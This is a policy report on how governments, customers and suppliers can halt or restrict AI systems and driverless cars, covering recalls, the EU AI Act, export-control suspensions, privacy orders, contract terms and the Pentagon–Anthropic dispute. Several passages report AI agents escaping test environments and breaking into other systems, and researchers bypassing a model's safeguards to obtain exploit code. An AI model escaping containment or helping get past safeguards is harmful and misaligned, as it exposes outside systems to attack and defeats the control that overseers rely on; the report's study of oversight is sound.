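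Waymo has had the same trouble with school buses. It reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive on before the lights had gone out. By the time it filed the recall in December 2025, every affected car had the new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether that update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

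In the school-bus recall, the June freeway recall and the Tesla recall, the manufacturer decided that its fix worked, the cars stayed on the road or returned to it, and incidents showed only later whether the manufacturer was right. Three cases are too few to say how often software recalls fail, and successful ones attract no second inquiry. Some do seem to go well, such as Waymo's other November recall, which concerned officers directing traffic by hand at junctions. It followed a single reported collision, and the company finished the update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall papers.

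In March 2026 more than 100 driverless cars run by Baidu, the Chinese internet company, stalled in Wuhan. China then stopped issuing new permits, which limited expansion without ending existing services. A fault that stops a whole fleet at once does more harm as the fleet grows, so a freeze on growth limits how bad the next outage can be. It also avoids disrupting passengers and cities that depend on the cars, and gives the authorities time to find the cause.

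But a freeze on new permits does nothing about the cars already on the road, including any that share the fault. It also burdens the wrong companies, since one that already has its permits can continue while a competitor whose cars have never stalled has to wait. The company whose cars broke down therefore has less reason to hurry with a repair than it would under an order against its own permit.

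### Why a permit makes a narrow restriction easy

The DMV could close freeways to Waymo and leave the rest of the service running because the permit already divided the service by type of road and by area. Waymo had described its cars' operation in those terms and the DMV had approved it, so the agency did not have to define "freeway operation" during an emergency.

Waymo could also comply without shutting down the rest of its service. It knows which of its cars can drive on freeways and what software each one runs, and it had already taken the cars off freeways on its own initiative in May. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's order only by cutting off everyone.

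A permit also shifts the burden of proof. In a recall, the product may stay in use unless someone identifies a defect. A permit holder may operate only with the regulator's approval, so the DMV could act on a pattern of incidents before anyone had established the cause or been hurt. A company under a partial restriction also has a strong reason to cooperate, because the DMV can restrict it further. Waymo, for example, could still have lost permission to drive on city streets.

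A narrow restriction also does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake, which should make a regulator more willing to impose it early. Waymo's passengers could still travel, although Engadget points out that some trips take longer or cost more without freeways. If the DMV's only choice had been to stop the whole service, it would have had to weigh the loss to passengers and Waymo's claim that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers against a series of incidents in which nobody was injured, and it might well have waited until someone was hurt.

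However, a permit's restrictions do not always match the danger. Construction zones are not a type of road, so the DMV closed every freeway in the state to Waymo's driverless cars, including long stretches with no roadworks. It still allowed the cars on city streets, which also have roadworks and police officers directing traffic. Speed is a fair reason to treat freeways differently, because a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed can kill. But to match the restriction exactly to the fault, a regulator would have needed to know which cars could reliably recognise a line of cones, and Waymo itself had misjudged this in June.

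## Governments and AI software: orders to suspend, withdraw or delete

Companies can sell most AI software, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, without a permit. Regulators therefore can't limit it by narrowing a permit, as the DMV did with Waymo. To stop such software, a government has to identify a law that the company is breaking, or a danger that some law covers, and order the company to act. The European Union passed a law that provides for such orders. Other governments have mostly relied on older laws about exports, personal data or unfair business practices.

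### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a system among the operator, the provider, national authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The duties on operators and providers cover high-risk systems. These include software used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review.

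The operator is usually the first to see that something is wrong. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires it to suspend a high-risk system that poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. The operator must inform the provider and the national authority "without undue delay", but it judges for itself whether it has reason to suspect a danger.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation assumes a firm can foresee and control the risks of its own activity. With agents, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how operators will use it, and operators often know little about the model. Article 20 of the Act partly closes this gap by requiring a provider that learns its system is dangerous to investigate the causes, with any operator that reported the danger, and to inform the authorities.

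Article 20 also requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions, under which a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers. A recall applies to systems that customers already have, which must be returned, taken out of service or disabled. An EU recall is therefore stronger than the American vehicle recalls that left Tesla's Autopilot available after an update.

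National authorities have been able to order a stop to the use of an AI system since 2 August 2026. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority must ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its country.

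Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that restricts an AI system notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system involves a practice that the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities across the EU have to restrict the system too. The operator has at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw the system, but that period starts after the authority's evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline. A dangerous system could therefore stay in use for much longer than three weeks.

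The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button, or something similar, to halt them in a safe state, where they do no further harm. Perez points out that no public authority may press it. An authority can still have a running system disabled as part of a recall, but it has to go through a company or use its own powers over the market.

An amendment published by the Council of the EU (2026) moves authority over some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, a model that can do many tasks and that developers build into many products. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products.

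### The Commission's power over models

Under Article 93, the Commission can also "request" that a provider restrict the availability of the model itself, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is an order in practice.

Several steps can come before a withdrawal. The AI Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The Commission has good reason to try this first, because withdrawing a model would break every product built on it.

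Providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable. Each signatory decides for itself whether a model's risks are unacceptable.

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The table lists the new dates, taken from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, alongside the powers that already apply.

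| Provision | Who acts | What they must or may do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(5) | Operator | Suspend use, and inform the provider and the authority | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
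| Article 79 | National authority | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days, then act itself | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines for refusal | Since 2 August 2026 |

National authorities can therefore issue orders before most of the rules they are meant to enforce take effect. An authority that evaluates a hiring tool today cannot fault it for breaking requirements that start in December 2027. For now, authorities can mainly base orders on the practices the Act bans and on its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, the bans expanded on 2 December 2026 to cover AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse.

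The Commission may soon use its powers over models. On 4 December 2026 Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

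Some lawyers think the Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. However, the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and agents that reach the open internet have real effects on other people's computers. It is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. The exemption would also be a weaker defence if the escaped agents ran on a model the company was already selling.

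### Seven binding laws out of forty

Few other AI laws provide for a stop. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international declarations, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. These requirements give a public body the power to order a halt, oblige a private party to carry one out, or oblige it to build in the means. The seven are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the requirements in the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws apply to a system in operation. The other four instruments provide for cutting off a service or a customer's right to use a system.

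Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and the provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall. The law's weakness is that these measures usually apply only after someone has been harmed. Systems already running when the law took effect have a grace period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, but the authorities can ask for their suspension on the basis of risk alone.

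Korea's older law on digital services allows the head of any central government agency to demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so a company ordered to shut down may not have one. Perez also doubts that a power shared across the central government, with no body responsible for it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

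China's rules focus mainly on controlling information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. The 2026 measures on human-like chatbots go further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the chatbot's functions or stop the service.

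California requires an AI provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. Other customers can keep using the system.

Governments can stop more AI than Perez's survey implies, though often with laws that are poorly suited to the problem. The survey counts thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots separately, and none of them has a binding stop. Counting them as one would raise the share of laws with a binding stop from seven in 40 to seven in 28, or a quarter. The survey also leaves out laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so it omits California's power over Waymo.

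### The Fable and Mythos withdrawal

The US government had no AI law of this kind when it decided to stop two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. It used export controls, under which companies may need a licence to supply sensitive technology to foreigners.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model. Fable was for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems.

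The US government's order to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. The government never published it, and Perez notes that its legal basis remains unstated.

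Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, because it could not check users' nationality in real time, but kept its other models available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic also warned that if the government treated every narrow bypass as grounds for a recall, releases of new models from all the leading companies would essentially stop.

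Those tests are strong evidence that this bypass did little harm, although the company ran them on its own product, but they are weaker evidence about what else might get past the safeguards. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government saw a bypass within three days of release, so it had some reason to worry about the next one. But it published no finding, so outsiders could not judge whether it had better evidence than the Amazon report.

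The government restored access to Mythos in stages. On 26 June it allowed the model back for selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. More than 100 companies and institutions were to get access, according to a source quoted in a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations could use the model without an export licence, but everyone else still needed one. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies.

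Fable returned after Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes Fable slightly less useful. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, although Mythos was still limited to approved organisations.

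In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed these commitments in a letter that Reuters saw, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised government partners early access to its most capable models, staff to help with their tests, and computing power for government research.

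The order covered two models for 18 days, but the commitments apply to models that Anthropic has yet to build. Some of the commitments extend cooperation that the company already wanted, and it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Still, it negotiated them while its best products were off the market, which left it in a weak position to refuse.

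A government can also get a company to limit a release without issuing an order. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, then released it fully in July. Perez attributes the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements. An executive order signed earlier in June did not give the government power to require approval before release.

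The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order less disruptive for Americans, but they might also make one more likely, because the government would face fewer complaints at home.

### Blocks under data protection law

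The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets European data protection authorities order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot processes personal data whenever someone logs in and types, so such an order can shut down the whole service in a country.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. It found that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked visitors from Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it required, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check.

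The Garante was mainly concerned about the data OpenAI had already used to train the model, and the four-week block removed none of it. The block protected Italians only from further use, and imperfectly, since users could appear to be in another country with a virtual private network (VPN). But it gave OpenAI a strong reason to negotiate quickly.

The Garante has used the same power against other companies, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. An authority can do little to force a company with no staff or assets in its territory to comply, and may need app stores to help enforce a block. South Korea's privacy regulator chose a narrower measure the following month. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there, but existing users could keep using it, and downloads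 resumed in April.

Where a company has its European base also affects who can stop its AI systems, because under the GDPR the authority in that country leads the company's cross-border cases. In 2023 OpenAI had no EU headquarters, so Italy could act alone. OpenAI has since set one up in Dublin. The Irish regulator made its 2026 request to X about Grok Bot under the same arrangement. Authorities in other countries can still act in an emergency, but their measures last at most three months.

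### Orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. FTC settlements have required companies to delete models as well as data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about the feature and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the facial data it had extracted without express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The order covered the models because a company that kept them would keep most of the benefit of its misconduct, even after deleting the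 photos. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model trained without Ever users' data, so the order probably had little effect on its business.

From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition that it had not developed itself to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of its shops. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to an order that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models developed from them. By its own account, Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, so the ban could only stop it from resuming. The company closed its last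 shops in 2025, before the five years were up.

Deletion is much harder to check than a ban. Inspectors can visit a shop to see whether it has facial recognition cameras, but a model is a computer file that an employee can copy in minutes, so watching a company delete one copy doesn't show that no others remain. The FTC relied on a sworn statement from Everalbum that it had deleted the models. A company that lies in such a statement risks prosecution for perjury and penalties for breaking the order, but the agency would struggle to catch it without an informant or a leak.

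Examining the models that remain helps only a little. Training changes a model's internal numbers slightly with each photo, and no particular number stores a particular face. Researchers can test whether a model responds to a photo as though it had been trained on it, but the results are probabilities and often unreliable. A company could also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers and then delete the old one. The new model would never have been trained on the disputed photos, but would retain much of what the old one had learned from them. An inspector would need reliable records of what went into each model, but the company under investigation keeps those records.

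In a joint opinion of December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that they too could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. Erasing a general-purpose model would be a far more drastic step than erasing Everalbum's models was, because many other companies' products may depend on it.

The FTC can also reverse its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order that had barred Rytr, a writing assistant, from generating customer reviews.

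### Bills before the US Congress

In the United States, a federal agency can punish deception and the Commerce Department can restrict exports, but no AI law allows an official to halt a dangerous model that is already running. Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation. The bill would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain incidents defined in the bill.

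The bill would avoid the gap in Korea's law by requiring companies to have the switch before anyone orders them to use it. Its intermediate options could also allow a narrower stop than the one in June. But it had just one cosponsor when it was introduced, and went to a House subcommittee.

Three other proposals have attracted more attention. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

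Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a permit system, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with this power could attach conditions to the approval and later narrow them, as the DMV does with driverless cars. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders by acting in unintended ways. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

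In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, S.B. 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including any copies and modified versions under their control. The bill would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk that Perez finds addressed in only one other proposal.

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

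## Customers, suppliers and platforms: contract terms and cut-offs

A customer can limit an AI system without any new law by writing limits into the purchase contract. Its bargaining position is strongest before it signs, because once staff have rebuilt their work around the system, the supplier knows that leaving would be expensive.

### What a buyer can ask for

Public bodies often publish their contract terms, so these are easier to study than private contracts. The European Union's model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They are voluntary, and a buyer attaches them to a main contract that deals with payment and liability. In the United States, the White House budget office issued guidance to federal agencies on buying AI in April 2025.

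The EU clauses require the parties to state the system's intended purpose in an annex. That may be enough for software that only gives advice, but a customer buying an agent should also list the actions it may take. A hotel might let a booking agent move reservations and refund up to €100, and require staff approval for anything else. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can predict everything an agent might try. The hotel can also enforce the limit itself by giving the agent an account that cannot make larger refunds.

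For high-risk systems, the EU clauses require automatic logs and require the supplier to cooperate with audits. A customer that withholds payment or ends the contract early may need those logs to prove that the system broke the terms. It should keep its own copy, since the supplier has an interest in how a failure is presented.

The supplier must also meet agreed levels of accuracy and correct a system that falls short. Corrections can take months, so the customer needs a separate right to suspend use in the meantime, ideally without having to prove a breach. The contract should also stop payments while use is suspended, or managers will hesitate to act. An operator in the EU needs the right to suspend use to meet its legal duty to suspend a dangerous high-risk system. Some customers also require the supplier to carry insurance.

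A customer's test results apply only to the model it tested. Providers regularly replace their models, and a new version that is better overall may be worse at one customer's task. Under the American guidance, agencies should therefore seek notice before a supplier adds new AI features. The Pentagon and its cloud providers go further and test each new Claude model before it goes into operational use, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

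The American guidance also recommends contract terms on moving data and passing on knowledge, so that an agency can change supplier. Under an executive order of July 2025 on political bias in language models, a supplier that breaks the contract and does not fix the breach within a reasonable time must pay for the removal of its own model.

### How many decisions to check

A contract that sets an error limit also needs a way to check whether the system is meeting it. For example, a contract might allow errors in 1% of decisions. Each week, the customer would check 300 randomly chosen decisions and suspend the system if seven or more were wrong.

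A system with an error rate of exactly 1% will average three errors in 300 decisions, but some weeks will be worse by chance. The Poisson distribution approximates this variation well. If the average is $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $k$ errors is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. With an average of three, the probabilities of zero to six errors add up to 96.65%, which leaves about a 3% chance of seven or more errors, and so a wrongful suspension, in a given week. A system with a 2% error rate averages six errors and has about a 39% chance of seven or more.

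Lowering the threshold to four errors would catch more bad systems, but it would also wrongly stop a compliant system in about 35% of weeks. To catch more bad systems without stopping more compliant ones, the customer has to check more decisions.

| Decisions checked each week | Suspend at | Chance of suspending a system with 1% errors | Chance of suspending a system with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
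| 300 | 7 errors | 3.4% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 17 errors | 2.7% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 29 errors | 3.4% | 97% |

If each check takes five minutes, 300 checks take 25 hours a week and 2,000 take about 167, the work of about four full-time employees. The smaller sample takes less staff time and still gives the customer an 86% chance of catching the system with a 2% error rate within four weeks, though the extra errors continue until then. Even a compliant system would be wrongly suspended once or twice a year on average. The customer could therefore respond to seven errors by requiring human approval and checking another 1,000 decisions, and halt the system only if the larger sample confirms the problem.

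The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the checkers recognise them, but a software update can cause a cluster of identical errors, and a tired checker may accept whatever the system decided. Sampling is also unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, a weekly sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one, so the contract should let a single serious error trigger a suspension, however the customer learns of it.

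### What a customer cannot do

A customer that suspends a system stops only its own use. If 40 insurers use the same faulty claims software and one suspends it, the other 39 keep using it, and a confidentiality clause may prevent that insurer from warning them.

Customers also cannot inspect the model itself. Reed and colleagues point out that suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when one company's technology is combined with another's. Even the Pentagon has to judge Claude from outside, by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier baselines. Such tests can reveal faults, but they cannot rule out those that appear only in untested situations.

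The more a customer depends on an AI system, the harder it is to stop using it. After President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had Claude in classified systems, gave its departments 180 days to stop using it. An office can replace a chat assistant in an afternoon, but military planners need a tested replacement before they give up software they rely on.

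The agencies that stopped using Claude in February did so on political instructions, with no reported fault in the product, and the change was easy to reverse. After a court blocked the order in March, the administration allowed employees and contractors to use Claude again, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). By then, one company with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

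In August 2025 the city of Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates, after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border officers access to Illinois data. Flock removed cameras but then put them back up without the city's permission, so Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered them. A contract for equipment in public places therefore needs a date for removing the equipment as well as an end date.

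The same month, Taco Bell's technology chief said the company was reconsidering where to use voice AI, which was taking orders at more than 500 of its drive-throughs. Customers had been posting the AI's mistakes online, along with pranks such as an order for 18,000 cups of water. The technology chief said staff might do better than the AI at busy restaurants.

### Suppliers that cut off a customer

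Most AI products depend on another company's model, computers or app store, and suppliers usually reserve the right to suspend a customer that breaks their terms. They may also cut off a customer for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool, amid reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf had less than five days' notice and had to find capacity elsewhere. Anthropic restored access when a different company bought Windsurf in July. Windsurf's customers could do little about the disruption except change tools.

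Suppliers can also cut off or restrict a customer's service because of how the customer uses it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's data. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy can therefore miss misuse until a journalist finds it. The cut-off was unlikely to end the surveillance, because the unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere weeks earlier.

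Apple and Google can stop new downloads of an app by removing it from their stores, but copies already on people's phones usually keep working. Regulators sometimes ask the stores to step in when they cannot act against the developer directly. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content and asked them to consider blocking it in Germany.

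### Amazon against Perplexity

A website may have no contract with the provider of an agent that visits it, and then has to rely on technical barriers or the courts. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It argued that Perplexity's shopping agent was a security risk and that the company had ignored repeated requests to stop. According to Amazon, Perplexity had agreed in 2024 to pause the agent's shopping, then started again and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that users should be able to choose their own AI, and that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they do not look at its advertisements, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports. Amazon could have both motives,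 since an agent with a customer's password is a security problem and also a threat to advertising revenue.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and ordered it to keep its shopping agent, Comet, off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. The Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user was accessing Amazon's servers because Comet shops only when a user directs it to (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). They added that a ban would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

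MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling concerned a temporary order, and the case continues in the trial court.

The ruling reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) is preliminary and concerns computer-access law, so the article goes a little too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. LinkedIn lost early rounds against hiQ under the same federal statute but eventually won through its contract terms. Amazon can also write its terms for customers instead of for Perplexity, and close the accounts of people who send agents. But it would then be turning away its own shoppers, which an injunction against Perplexity would not have required.

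### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon wanted to use the system more widely than its supplier, Anthropic, would allow. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the policy technically, so the two bans depended on the contract.

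In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

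If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the argument was mainly about who decides. Pentagon officials feared that a supplier with a say over lawful uses could hold up a military operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Thayer (2026) similarly defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company stated its limits in advance and that a customer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere.

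The Pentagon could have done that. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth said at a meeting on 24 February that he had many to choose from. But he gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies linked to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

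That announcement went far beyond a customer's usual power to stop its own use. A defence contractor would have had to drop Claude even in work unrelated to the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Lawfare argues that the government needs no extraordinary powers to stop using a supplier.

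Hegseth made the designation formal in early March under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | A 2011 procurement law aimed at sabotage of military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
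| Kind of risk required | That an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | That a supplier may "manipulate" a product, whatever its motive |
| Anthropic's public criticism | The government retaliated against it | It did not cause the designation |
| Effect | Blocks that designation and the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from contractors' work for the Pentagon |

Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found the evidence of danger weak. The government had dropped its suggestion that Anthropic could access a model after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only its distrust of the company. The government did not seem very afraid of Anthropic either. It had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael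 emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The Washington court gave the Pentagon more latitude. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered versions, and held that the company's good intentions did not matter. It also relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to cover a supplier that openly states its restrictions and honestly enforces them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain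 risk* (2026).

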